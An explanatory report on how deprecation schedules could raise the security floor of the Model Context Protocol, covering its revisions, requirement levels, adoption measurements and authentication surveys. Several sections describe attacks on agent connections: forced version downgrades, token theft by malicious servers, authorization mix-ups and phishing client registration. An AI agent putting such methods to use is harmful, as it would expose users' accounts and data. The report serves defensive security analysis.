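# Using Deprecation Schedules to Raise Safety Requirements for AI Agent Protocols

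## Deprecation, removal and the security floor

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as searching databases, editing files and sending messages, as well as writing text. An agent protocol is a shared set of rules for the requests and replies an agent exchanges with tools, data or other agents. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. OpenAI, Amazon and Google back it. According to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), it now supports more than 170,000 tools.

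Protocol maintainers periodically publish a new version, deprecate parts of the old one, and eventually remove them. They often do this for speed or tidiness, but the same process could improve safety. If each version required slightly stronger safeguards than the last, such as better proof of identity or human approval before risky actions, and older versions stopped working on dates announced in advance, the minimum level of safety would rise step by step. Engineers have tried this with web encryption, email and other parts of the internet, and it has sometimes worked. It is easy to get wrong, largely because "deprecated" sounds like "removed", though deprecated features often still work.

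### A single tool call

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called the client sends requests on the agent's behalf to a server, which answers them and offers tools or data. The client usually sits inside an application that people already use. In an example from the MCP documentation, the code editor Visual Studio Code opens one client for the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another for a server that handles files on the user's machine.

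Suppose someone asks a chat application about the weather in New York. With the sample messages in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the exchange runs like this:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a description of each tool on offer: here a tool with the name `get_weather`, a line on what it does, and a note that it needs a location.
2. The client passes the description to the language model. The model picks the tool and fills in "New York".
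3. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the location.
4. The server looks up the weather and sends back a short text: 72°F, partly cloudy. The client hands the text to the model, which writes the answer that the user sees.

The model never contacts the server itself. An agent does everything in MCP through messages like these, and their format is the same whether the tool reports the temperature or wipes a database. A safety rule therefore has to govern either what the client does before it sends the call, such as asking the user, or what the server does when the call arrives, such as checking who sent it. In the current version, each request also carries the date of the protocol version it follows, 2026-07-28, and a server can refuse a request based on that date alone.

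### What MUST, SHOULD and MAY commit anyone to

Specifications usually grade the strength of their rules with terms defined in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), a short note for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most internet protocols. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a rule that a developer may ignore for "valid reasons in particular circumstances" after weighing the consequences. MAY marks an optional feature, which one developer may include and another leave out.

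MCP's rule about human oversight of tool calls is a SHOULD. Its maintainers recommend that a person always be in the loop with the ability to deny a call, and that applications show confirmation prompts. An application that makes every call without asking anyone can still conform if its developer had a reason, and nobody checks the reason. The server has no grounds for treating a missing prompt as a breach, and it couldn't see the prompt anyway. Similarly, under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the rules for MCP over the web, servers SHOULD "implement proper authentication for all connections", so a server that lets anybody in can still conform.

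The security floor is the weakest behaviour that participants will still accept from one another. A SHOULD may well improve average behaviour, since careful developers follow it, but it doesn't raise the floor because careless developers can ignore it without consequence.

A MUST does better, though less than one might expect. MCP servers MUST sanitise the output of their tools, but a client has little way of telling whether a given server does. A rule about tool names is easier to enforce. In the 2026-07-28 version, a tool call over the web states the tool's name both in the body of the message and in a header, which a company's network filter can read without opening the message. If the two names differ, a server that processes the body MUST reject the request with an error, so a violation by the client shows up immediately.

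Somebody still has to build servers that do the rejecting, and standards bodies generally leave that to others. *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) disclaims any attempt to mandate the use of a standard or "to police its usage". As Bucknall and colleagues point out, third parties who implement MCP can likewise deviate from its text, and it spreads because each new adopter makes it more useful to the next, without anyone having to order its use.

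### Four events that people confuse

When people speak of an old version as retired, they could mean any of four things.

They might mean only that a newer revision has appeared. A revision is a version of the Model Context Protocol specification, named by its date. The earlier revisions stayed in place as finished documents after 2026-07-28 was published, and software that followed them kept running. A client or server may support several revisions at once.

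A deprecated feature is still in the specification and still works, but it has been marked for removal. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project deprecated Sampling, among other things, and promised that it would keep working for at least twelve months. Sampling lets a server ask the client's language model to write something for it. The IETF describes the deprecation of web resources in the same way: "The act of deprecation does not change any behavior of the resource." Deprecation usefully warns developers not to build anything new on the feature, but existing programs that use it run exactly as they did before.

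Or they might mean that the feature has been removed from the current specification. Removed features often stay in use. Most developers use MCP through a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made code library, and the Model Context Protocol project's policy does not require an SDK to drop a feature when the specification does. The July 2026 revision removed the `initialize` handshake, the exchange that opened a connection in every earlier revision. By default, a client built with the official TypeScript SDK still opens with that handshake, as Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* explains. In November 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* that 73% of the listed servers whose version they could observe accepted only that handshake.

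The remaining possibility is a switch-off, in which a client or server in actual use stops accepting the old version. Any MCP server operator can do this at any time. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) allows a server to reject a version that it recognizes but its operator has chosen not to support, as long as it replies with a list of the versions it does support. Clients can refuse too. The database company pgEdge built an MCP server that at first answered every client with the 2024-11-05 revision, whichever one the client had requested. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could not fall back to a revision that old and refused the connection. The server now answers with the newest suitable revision it supports.

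The security floor rises only when companies stop accepting the old version. Deprecation and removal change the documents, which tell everyone what is coming and give a date for refusing the old version. But a company can refuse an old version years before the authors delete it from the specification, or keep accepting it for years afterwards.

### Fallback

A protocol might have two versions, of which only version 2 requires a server to prove who it is. A client might accept both but prefer version 2.

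A client that prefers version 2 but still accepts version 1 has a security floor of version 1. It usually requests version 2 and gets it, but it falls back to version 1 when a server doesn't support the newer version. A dishonest server can exploit this by claiming to support only version 1, which lets it avoid the proof that version 2 requires. The client can't distinguish this server from one that is actually old. An attacker on the network can also force a fallback by blocking the client's version 2 request to an honest, up-to-date server, because the client treats the lack of a response as a sign that the server is old. The preference for version 2 therefore doesn't protect the client from anyone who wants it to use version 1.

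In a typical downgrade attack, an adversary interferes with the messages so that the two sides end up in a weaker mode than they prefer and support (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018, *What's in a Downgrade?*). Web browsers that retried failed connections with SSL 3.0, an older encryption protocol, were vulnerable to this attack.

A small table can show the whole pattern. MCP's compatibility rules follow this pattern: the handshake revisions correspond to version 1, and the revisions since July 2026 to version 2.

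| | Server accepts only 1 | Server accepts 1 and 2 | Server accepts only 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Client accepts only 1** | Version 1 | Version 1 | No connection |
| **Client accepts 1 and 2** | Version 1 | Version 2, unless something forces a fallback | Version 2 |
| **Client accepts only 2** | No connection | Version 2 | Version 2 |

Either side can keep version 1 out of a connection by accepting only version 2, provided it can tell which version it is getting, and sometimes it can't. Alashwali and Rasmussen describe attacks on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, in which the client supported only strong encryption but the server still supported a weak kind for the sake of old clients. The attacker changed the client's opening message to request weak encryption, then changed the server's reply to show strong encryption. The server's signature did not cover the choice of encryption,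 so the client accepted weak keys without noticing.

In MCP, one setting can determine whether a client falls back to an older protocol version. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class McpClientOptions*, a client in the official C# SDK tries the July 2026 revision first by default. If the server does not answer within five seconds, the client falls back to the old handshake, so a slow or deliberately delayed reply could be enough to trigger the fallback. If the developer sets a version, that version becomes the minimum, and the client fails with an error rather than use an older one. The TypeScript SDK's automatic mode is more careful over the web, where it treats silence as an outage and does not fall back.

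An attacker's gain from a fallback to an older version depends on what the newer version added. For example, a company's filter might let through any request with `get_weather` in its header. The July 2026 revision requires the server to check that the body asks for the same tool. Older revisions don't require this check, so the header could read `get_weather` while the body calls something destructive. MCP's maintainers therefore say that filters relying on these headers SHOULD reject requests in older versions.

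Developers keep fallback because they want to reach everyone. A client that refuses version 1 immediately loses the installed base, meaning the deployed software that still depends on that version, in return for protection against attacks that may never come. But supporting old versions costs money, and at a March 2026 meeting of MCP's maintainers, large implementers complained that doing so indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt".

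### Who can move the floor

If the operator of one small server refuses version 1, the security floor rises only for that server's connections, and the operator loses every client that has not upgraded. If the maker of a very popular client refuses it, thousands of server operators have to upgrade or lose that client's users. That client maker is a gatekeeper, meaning a party whose refusal cuts non-compliant participants off from many users. A ratchet is a series of dated steps, each of which raises the floor and is not reversed. It is hard to see how a ratchet could work without at least one gatekeeper, though the gatekeeper need not be the body that wrote the protocol.

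Several kinds of party have some hold on the floor of an agent protocol:

- Specification authors control the text and its dates. For MCP these are the Core Maintainers, who under Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* approve each deprecation and decide each removal.
- SDK maintainers control the defaults, which matter because many developers never change them.
- Client vendors, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, control which servers their users' agents will connect to.
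- Directories of servers, such as the official MCP Registry, control which servers people can easily find.
- Buyers, above all large companies and public agencies, control what they will pay for, and can write a minimum version into a contract.
- Regulators control what is lawful, and can make an old version a liability for whoever still runs it.

Bucknall and colleagues credit the eventual spread of encrypted web pages to several pressures at once: a free service that made the necessary certificates easy to get, browsers that warned users about unencrypted sites, and a US government order that federal websites support encryption by the end of 2016. None of this required a new version of the protocol, because the technology had been in place since the late 1990s.

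Older protocols offer evidence on whether the bodies that write agent protocols, and the companies whose products dominate their use, can raise the security floor by issuing new versions and retiring old ones on a schedule. Deprecations of those older protocols were either completed or stalled. A deprecation is completed when the parties whose products are widely used have stopped accepting the old version and have not resumed, so that software which depends on it fails in ordinary use. It has stalled when the old version still works for most people, whatever the body that wrote it has announced or deleted, or when the date has slipped so often that nobody plans around it.

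By this measure, wide adoption of a new version does not by itself raise the floor. If 95% of traffic uses version 2 but clients still accept version 1, the floor is version 1, and attackers will look for it. A gatekeeper can also switch off an old version for the public but exempt large customers. The floor then rises for some users but not others, and the terms of the exemption matter more than the date of the switch-off.

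## The Model Context Protocol's revisions and its 2026 deprecation policy

MCP's maintainers published five revisions between November 2024 and July 2026. Four of them changed the rules about who may use a server, generally making them stricter each time. The maintainers deprecated some features without giving a date and removed others without notice until the summer of 2026, when they adopted a written policy for retiring features.

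### How the access rules tightened

The 2024-11-05 revision had no authorization rules, so operators who wanted to restrict access had to devise their own method and hope that clients would support it. The 2025-03-26 revision offered a common method built on OAuth 2.1. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on an account held by another, without sharing the password.

Suppose someone wants an agent to read their calendar through an MCP server. The client opens the user's browser at an authorization server, a service that checks who the user is and issues permissions. The user signs in and approves the request. The browser passes a one-time code back to the client, which exchanges it for an access token, a string that the client attaches to every later request. The calendar server checks the token before it answers.

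This shuts out people who merely find the server's address, but it does less to stop a dishonest server. Suppose the same agent also uses a recipe server run by a crook. If the client gives the recipe server a token that the calendar server would also accept, the crook can copy the token and read the calendar. The 2025-06-18 revision addressed this by requiring clients to name the server they want a token for (in the `resource` parameter) and requiring servers to refuse tokens meant for any other server. It also classified MCP servers as OAuth resource servers, which check tokens and can leave issuing them to a separate service. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that developers still widely omit both the parameter and the server's check.

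An authorization server must also identify the program requesting access. This is difficult in MCP because a client may connect to servers whose operators have never heard of it. The early revisions relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which an unknown client sends the authorization server its name and return address and immediately receives an identifier. Little stops a phishing program from registering under the name of a well-known assistant. The 2025-11-25 revision added an alternative, Client ID Metadata Documents, in which the client's identifier is a web address where its maker publishes the client's name and the return addresses it may use. An impostor who wants authorization codes sent to their own website would therefore first need control of the maker's website. The protection is weaker for desktop programs because their return address is the user's own machine, regardless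 of who wrote them.

The 2026-07-28 revision addressed mix-up attacks, in which a client confuses one authorization server with another. The attacker runs an authorization server, and when the client starts to sign in there, that server forwards the user's browser to the legitimate authorization server for the user's calendar. The user signs in as usual. The client treats the resulting authorization code as coming from the attacker's server and sends it there, which gives the attacker a code for the calendar.

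Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the official list of changes in the July revision, requires a client to compare the `iss` field in the reply, which names the authorization server that sent it, with the server the client recorded at the start. However, authorization servers SHOULD include that field but don't have to, and the client has to check it only when it is present, so the client has nothing to compare if the honest server leaves it out. Clients must also store credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and never present them to another. Otherwise an MCP server could switch to a new authorization server and have the client send its secrets there.

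The same revision deprecated Dynamic Client Registration in favour of the metadata documents. Dynamic Client Registration remains available for authorization servers that do not support the replacement, which is still an IETF draft. The next MCP revision has to update its reference from draft 00 to draft 03.

The rules above apply only to software that uses authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current text, still includes the sentence "Authorization is **OPTIONAL** for MCP implementations", as it has since March 2025. Implementations that support authorization and run over the web SHOULD follow the rules. Local servers, which the client starts as programs on the same machine, SHOULD NOT follow them and instead take their credentials from the environment they run in.

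Every MUST in the access rules therefore applies only to developers who choose to implement those rules. According to Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), 40.55% of live remote servers in one count exposed their tools without authentication. Stricter rules may also discourage developers from opting in, because each new rule adds work for those who implement authorization and none for those who skip it. In July, the Model Context Protocol project reported that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization.

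### What went wrong before the policy

MCP clients originally reached remote servers through HTTP+SSE, keeping one connection open to receive the server's messages and sending their own requests to a separate address. The 2025-03-26 revision replaced HTTP+SSE with Streamable HTTP, which needs a single address, and deprecated the old transport without a removal date. A year later, developers were still asking on the project's discussion board when HTTP+SSE would be removed.

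The same revision introduced batching, a feature of MCP's message format, JSON-RPC, that let a client send several requests in one message. The next revision, less than three months later, removed it with no deprecation period. Developers who had added batching in March had to remove it in June, while those who had ignored the HTTP+SSE notice faced no consequences. Other parameters were labeled "soft-deprecated", and it was unclear whether that meant something different. The Agentic AI Foundation wrote of the period before the policy that "Breaking changes could arrive without warning."

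In April 2026 Den Delimarsky, one of MCP's two lead maintainers, proposed a fix in SEP-2596. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) cites all of these cases as its motivation. Contributors propose changes to MCP through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), which become Final when the maintainers have accepted and completed them. SEP-2596 had become Final by 14 July 2026, and the revision two weeks later put it into effect.

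### How a feature leaves the specification

Each feature of the core specification is now in one of three states. An Active feature is in the current revision, and the maintainers have no plan to remove it. Deprecated features still work, and Removed features appear only in older revisions. Under the policy, features include messages, transports and rules of behaviour.

A feature moves through the states like this:

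1. A contributor writes a SEP that names the feature, gives a reason for retiring it and explains what its users should do instead. One reason is that another feature now covers the same uses. Others are a security, privacy or interoperability risk that nobody can fix in place, and adoption too small to justify the upkeep.
2. The Core Maintainers approve the SEP and put a notice in the draft of the next revision. The feature is still Active at this point.
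3. The maintainers publish that revision. The feature becomes Deprecated, and a clock of at least twelve months starts. Any replacement must itself be Active by then.
4. Once the clock runs out, the Core Maintainers may drop the feature from the next revision they publish. They need no second SEP, though they must confirm that the replacement is still Active.

Because the deprecation period starts when a revision is published, all features deprecated in that revision share one start date, which developers can track without following individual proposals. A public registry lists each deprecated feature with its replacement and its earliest removal. The registry only collects notices from elsewhere in the specification and has no force of its own.

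The policy sets a minimum deprecation window of twelve months but no maximum. Extending or shortening the official timeline requires a SEP, but the maintainers can postpone a removal indefinitely by not deciding on it. A SEP can also restore a Deprecated feature to Active, and if the maintainers deprecate it again, the full window starts over. The policy therefore guarantees developers a period of notice but doesn't commit anyone to removing the feature. This protects people who depend on old features, but it is a rather weak promise that minimum safety requirements will rise.

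Delimarsky argued that a long deprecation does little harm. Maintainers at a March 2026 meeting had been reluctant to promise more than about a year because the field moves so fast, and some thought even that might burden SDK developers. Since removal is optional, a feature can stay as long as people need it. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about web interfaces, calls the policy "genuinely good" and also discusses a suggestion that such notice matters less for agents, because a model can work out how to use a changed interface. That might be true when the wording of a tool's description changes, since the model reads it, but not when a handshake or sign-in changes, since ordinary client code handles those without the model seeing them.

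If no in-place fix exists, the Core Maintainers may shorten the deprecation window for a feature that has a vulnerability with a published security advisory or that attackers are demonstrably exploiting. At least ninety days must still pass between the deprecation and the earliest removal.

The policy relies on SDK maintainers to pass on deprecation warnings. MCP ranks its official SDKs in three tiers. Six are in Tier 1 (TypeScript, Python, C#, Go, Rust and Ruby), according to an MCP blog post of 30 October 2026 reproduced in Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026). Tier 1 SDKs must pass all of the project's conformance tests and support each new revision by its release date. When a feature becomes Deprecated, they MUST mark the corresponding code as deprecated in their next release, and they SHOULD show a warning when a program uses it. An SDK that persistently fails to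 do this can lose its tier.

The Python SDK warns developers about deprecated features fairly aggressively. Python normally hides deprecation warnings from most users, so the maintainers gave theirs a different type that appears everywhere by default. *Deprecated features*, the SDK's guide to the changes, still describes deprecation as "advisory", and a developer can silence every warning with one line of code.

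### The revision that broke things anyway

The 2026-07-28 revision adopted the twelve-month rule and removed the `initialize` handshake, protocol-level sessions and `ping` without a deprecation period. Sessions had let a server remember a client from one request to the next, and `ping` checked that the other side was still there. All three were protocol messages or behaviour of the kind the policy covers.

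The maintainers had some excuse for skipping the notice period. The proposals to delete the handshake and sessions date from June 2025 and March 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of SEPs, so both came before Delimarsky's. The official SDKs can also still communicate with older software, which reduced the disruption. But the first time the rule applied, it showed that maintainers will skip a notice period when they want a change badly enough. The next feature that is inconvenient to keep will be a better test of the policy.

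Even the features that did get twelve months changed immediately in practice. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal to deprecate Sampling, which lets a server use the client's language model, "wire-level behavior is unchanged" during the deprecation, meaning that the messages stay the same. But another proposal in the same revision replaced how servers send requests to clients. With the Python SDK, a server that calls the old sampling function over a 2026-07-28 connection gets the deprecation warning and then an error. The function works only over connections that use an older revision. The new revision still supports Sampling in a different form, so the promise holds for the feature, but developers must rewrite their code to use it there.

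### Working out the dates

The registry is Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features*. Its row for Dynamic Client Registration gives 2026-07-28 as the revision that deprecated it and "First revision released on or after 2027-07-28" as the earliest removal. (The row cites an ordinary pull request, although the policy requires a SEP for every deprecation.)

To turn that into a date, one needs the release calendar. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, announced in November that new revisions will generally appear on the last Tuesday of March and September. The next is due on 30 March 2027, which is too early. The one after that is due on 28 September 2027. Dynamic Client Registration can therefore disappear from the specification fourteen months after its deprecation at the soonest. The same calculation covers most of the registry:

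| Feature | Earliest removal in the registry | First scheduled revision that could omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Client Registration | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 | 28 September 2027 |
| Sampling | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 | 28 September 2027 |
| Roots (the client tells the server which folders to work in) | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 | 28 September 2027 |
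| Logging (the server sends log messages to the client) | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 | 28 September 2027 |
| HTTP+SSE | Three months after SEP-2596 became Final | 30 March 2027 |

Features deprecated from now on will probably wait longer for removal, because the last Tuesday of a month usually falls a day or two earlier than it did the year before. If the maintainers deprecate a feature in the revision of 30 March 2027, its twelve months end on 30 March 2028, two days after the last Tuesday of that month. On a literal reading, the feature then has to stay until September 2028. In most years, a twelve-month minimum will therefore work out at eighteen months. This is presumably an accident, since Delimarsky's proposal describes the window as spanning two six-month release cycles. The maintainers could fix this by publishing a revision a few days late.

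The ninety-day emergency route has a similar problem. If researchers found an exploited flaw in a feature this winter and the maintainers deprecated the feature in the March 2027 revision, the ninety days would end on 28 June, but the next scheduled revision is three months later. Unless the maintainers published an extra revision, the route would take six months, on top of the wait for the March revision.

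The dates can also move. In its roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) moved the target for the next revision from December 2026 to March 2027. Under the new calendar, a proposal that isn't ready moves to a later revision instead of delaying the release, which should make delays rarer.

### Three months or a year for HTTP+SSE

HTTP+SSE has two conflicting official end dates. The registry allows removal as early as three months after SEP-2596 became Final, which is mid-October 2026 at the latest. The "year-long offramp" promised in the July release post would run to 28 July 2027.

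The three-month figure comes from the policy itself. Delimarsky reasoned that HTTP+SSE had already been deprecated for well over a year, and that restarting the deprecation period would give developers a second window they didn't need. The three months were a short additional grace period. The release post came out two weeks after the policy became Final, but it can't amend the policy, which requires a SEP for any extension.

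Both statements can hold, though, because three months is only the earliest point at which the maintainers may remove HTTP+SSE, and they can still wait a year. The choice affects only one scheduled revision, in March 2027. The policy would let them drop HTTP+SSE from that revision, but the release post suggests they won't.

As of 26 November 2026, the draft of the March revision still listed HTTP+SSE as deprecated, and the Model Context Protocol's draft registry recorded no removals under the policy. Proposals for March must be complete by a soft freeze in mid-January, after which the maintainers accept only fixes and clarifications. A removal decision needs no new proposal, so it could perhaps still come after the freeze. Removal in September 2027 looks more likely, when HTTP+SSE will have been deprecated for two and a half years.

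Removal may also have less effect than the word suggests. The registry's link for HTTP+SSE leads to the 2024-11-05 revision, which fully defines the transport. The current text contains only guidance on staying compatible with it, and SDKs may continue to support the transport after that guidance is removed.

The adopted policy sets one twelve-month minimum for every feature, and the only tiers in MCP's process rank SDKs. Some unofficial accounts give other dates. A blog by AgentReady describes a policy with three tiers of notice and puts HTTP+SSE in "Tier 2", with eighteen months' notice and removal no earlier than January 2028. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecation policy*, an official page on the PHP SDK's site, tells developers that removing a feature takes a separate SEP, which the final text does not require.

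### Gaps that the policy leaves open

Delimarsky's proposal ends with a list of unsolved problems, a couple of which could undermine the rest of the proposal. One is that the policy does not set how long an SDK has to support an old revision. If an SDK supports only the latest one, a developer who updates rarely could jump from a version released before the deprecation to one released after the removal, and never see a warning. Delimarsky suggests requiring Tier 1 SDKs to support every revision from at least the past twelve months, which would close the gap, but leaves that for a separate amendment.

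Developers who don't use an official SDK get no warning unless they read the changelog. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, attaches deprecation notices to its servers' replies. An MCP server could in principle do the same, but the protocol has no such signal.

The project also has no shared data on who uses which features. Negligible adoption is one ground for deprecation, and for now the evidence for it is whatever SDK maintainers report. The living version of the policy, on the Model Context Protocol's community pages, has since added a catch-all ground, "any other reasons the Core Maintainers deem appropriate", so the maintainers may not need adoption data to deprecate a feature.

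Another problem is that every Active feature gets the same twelve-month deprecation window, however new it is. Kubernetes allows shorter windows for features marked as experimental. Under the current rule, a mistake like batching would have to stay in the specification for a year. Perhaps that will make maintainers more careful about adding features, including safeguards.

### Using a removal policy to add a requirement

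The deprecation policy covers removing features from the protocol, but raising safety requirements usually means adding something, such as a new mandatory check.

The policy doesn't prevent this, but it has no state for a requirement that is planned but not yet in force. New requirements in the July 2026 revision, such as the `iss` check and the headers that name the tool, took effect as soon as the revision did. The maintainers could change "OPTIONAL" to "REQUIRED" in the authorization text the same way, with no notice beyond the usual release preparation. But the change would bind only software written to the new revision. The protocol's versioning rules set no minimum version, so the operator of an open server could stay on an older revision for as long as clients kept accepting it.

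A cleverer approach is to treat the lax behaviour as a feature and deprecate it. The maintainers did roughly this with Dynamic Client Registration. They provided a better method and listed the worse one for removal, without having to write a rule that clients prove who they are. This approach works well when the lax behaviour has a name and a replacement.

On paper, the maintainers could deprecate open servers in the same way, since rules of behaviour count as features and the OAuth framework is a ready replacement. The grounds for deprecation would be harder to meet. A security risk qualifies only if nobody can mitigate it in place, and an operator can mitigate an open server by switching authorization on. The emergency route would be unavailable for the same reason, so the maintainers would probably have to use the catch-all ground.

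Forbidding open servers would also take time. A new proposal would have to become Final by the mid-January freeze to get into the March 2027 revision, so September 2027 is more realistic. Twelve months later is 28 September 2028, two days after the last Tuesday of that month, when the next September revision would be due. By the letter of the policy, the first revision that could forbid open servers would therefore be that of March 2029, and servers on older revisions could ignore it.

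SDK maintainers can move faster because they set the defaults. By default, the Python SDK leaves it to the developer's code to refuse tokens meant for another server. It now warns developers who leave the relevant setting blank, and from version 3.0 it will refuse such tokens by default in servers that have declared their own address. Version 3.0 will also require some clients to state which authorization server issued their credentials. At present, a client that doesn't state this lets the MCP server decide who receives those credentials. In both cases, the maintainers have scheduled a new requirement by deprecating the option to leave a value unset.

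The tier system has a similar effect. Under SEP-2484, a technical proposal cannot become Final without conformance tests, and Tier 1 SDKs must pass them all. A new MUST in the specification therefore reaches the most widely used libraries by release day, even if the developers who use them have not read it. The Ruby SDK already rejects input that earlier releases accepted. Its versioning policy allows such changes to fix security problems or failures to follow the specification.

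MCP's next access rules may be optional. The maintainers' roadmap prioritizes proof of possession, which ties a token to a secret that only the right client holds, so a thief who copies the token can't use it. The maintainers are developing it as an extension, and MCP's rules make extensions optional for both clients and servers.

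## How far MCP servers and clients have followed the specification

Four months after the July 2026 revision, most of the MCP servers that outsiders could examine still accepted only older revisions. Researchers call the revisions with the `initialize` handshake "legacy MCP" and those without it "modern MCP".

### Two looks at the same thousand endpoints

Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 of the roughly 31,000 entries in the official MCP Registry that listed a usable web address, and took one address, or endpoint, from each. On 24 October 2026 they sent each endpoint two requests without logging in, the old `initialize` and the modern `server/discover`, which is for listing the versions a server supports. They repeated both requests on 24 November.

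| What the endpoint accepted | 24 October | 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy handshake only | 499 | 400 |
| Both | 98 | 123 |
| Modern request only | 29 | 26 |
| Neither, without a login | 292 | 275 |
| Neither, because it was unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Neither, for other reasons | 42 | 57 |

Among endpoints whose version was visible, the legacy-only share fell from 79.7% in October to 72.9% a month later. Upgrades account for only part of the drop. Of the 499 endpoints that were legacy-only in October, 27 had added modern support by the second check, while 77 no longer had a visible version, most of them because a single host's encrypted connections failed that day. Among the 540 endpoints whose version was visible on both dates, the legacy-only share fell from 78.1% to 73.1%.

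Sixteen of the 27 upgrades were under one domain, so they may reflect a single change by one company. In October, those 16 and one other endpoint had required a login for the modern request but accepted the old handshake without one, so they may already have supported modern MCP. Excluding all endpoints that behaved this way leaves 10 upgrades among 386 endpoints, or 2.6% instead of 6.4%.

Modern support spread a little, but no endpoint whose version was visible on both dates stopped accepting legacy MCP. The 27 that added the modern version all kept the legacy handshake, as did the 98 that already accepted both versions in October. One endpoint that had accepted only modern requests began to accept the legacy handshake as well.

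Of the 824 endpoints, 275 revealed nothing without a login, and these may well be the better-run ones. Even if all 275 supported modern MCP in November, 400 endpoints, or 49%, would still have been legacy-only. If none did, the figure would be 82%. Wang and colleagues also probed from a single location and sent no nonsense request as a control, so an endpoint that gives the same answer to everything could have been counted as modern. Publishers with more registry entries count for more in the sample, regardless of how many people use their servers.

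An earlier preprint by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, cited in the November study, reports a test of 188 servers about four weeks after the July revision. It used the same pair of requests, plus a control, and found modern support in 3 servers (1.6%). That figure and the 27% found in November don't establish a trend because the two samples differ too much. Of the 991 entries in the later sample whose registry history was available, 581 first appeared after Sunkavalli's first round, so many of the legacy-only endpoints are probably new listings rather than old servers that nobody has updated.

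The Agentic AI Foundation gave a more positive account in July, describing support for the new revision from Amazon, Supabase and others within days. Both accounts can be right, since a few large vendors can move quickly while thousands of small operators don't.

The version a server reports may not show which versions it supports. In November, 112 endpoints listed 2026-07-28 as their only supported version, but at least 86 of them also accepted the old handshake. In April 2026, the scanning company Censys found 12,520 exposed services, 89.4% of which reported version 2025-03-26 (*MCP Servers on the Internet*). Censys took this for the latest version, although two newer ones existed. A legacy server normally returns the version the client requests if it supports that version, so the 89.4% may mostly reflect what Censys' probe requested.

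### What it would cost to refuse legacy MCP

If the maker of a popular client had refused legacy MCP on 24 November, the client would have lost 400 of the 549 endpoints whose version was visible, or 73%. If the maker had instead ignored the July revision altogether, the client would have lost only 26. Browser makers lost about 1% of connections or less when they dropped old versions of TLS, so an MCP client maker faces a much harder decision. Wang and colleagues advise client makers who want broad reach to keep the fallback to legacy MCP.

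The comparison with browsers is a bit unfair because the browser figures count connections and the MCP figures count endpoints, many of which probably have hardly any users. If most tool calls go to the large vendors that upgraded early, refusing legacy MCP would break far fewer than 73% of calls. A client vendor could calculate the share of its own calls that would break from its logs.

A less drastic cut-off would refuse only the two oldest revisions, which predate the rule that a server must refuse tokens meant for another server. In November, 523 endpoints accepted the handshake when Wang's probe requested the 2025-11-25 revision. Of these, 338 agreed to that revision, 65 chose 2025-06-18, and 120 chose one of the two oldest. A client using this cut-off would therefore have lost at most 120 of the 549 endpoints, or 22%. The gain would be uncertain, because a server can agree to a revision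 without following its rules.

Waiting would make any cut-off cheaper, and the two rounds of measurement allow a rough guess at how much. If 6.4% of the remaining legacy-only endpoints added modern support every month, the share after eight months would be

72.9% × (1 − 0.064)⁸ ≈ 43%.

On the stricter count of 2.6% a month, the figure would be about 59%. Eight months from 24 November is late July 2027, when the twelve-month minimum runs out for the first features deprecated under MCP's new policy. At either rate, a client maker that refused legacy MCP then would still lose access to a large share of visible endpoints.

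But two observations are too few to establish a rate, because the difference between them could come from a steady trend or from one company updating many endpoints at once. When Wang and colleagues allowed for endpoints that share a domain, the 95% interval for the monthly share ran from 1.6% to 16.4%, which would leave from 64% down to 17% legacy-only after eight months. The calculation also assumes a fixed population, although new endpoints keep joining the registry. Wang and colleagues plan a third round for around 24 December, which should help somewhat.

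### How many servers check who is calling

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked at access control instead of versions. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, and sent each one an MCP handshake. They confirmed 7,973 live servers:

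| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Many of the open servers probably do little harm. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection, and most were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's customer database intended for internal use, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

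They then tested how well servers had implemented OAuth. Their method required Dynamic Client Registration, which MCP's maintainers have since deprecated, so they began with the 1,118 servers that offered it. After they removed duplicates, broken servers and 316 that were behind strict corporate access controls, 119 were left. All 119 had at least one flaw, and 115 had a flaw in client registration. In the typical case, an attacker registers a client whose return address is the attacker's website, then tricks a user into approving it.

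Many of the other flaws involved fallback to weaker security. Since March 2025, the MCP specification has required clients to use PKCE, which uses a one-time secret to make a stolen authorization code useless. But some authorization servers also accepted sign-ins without PKCE, so an attacker could leave it out.

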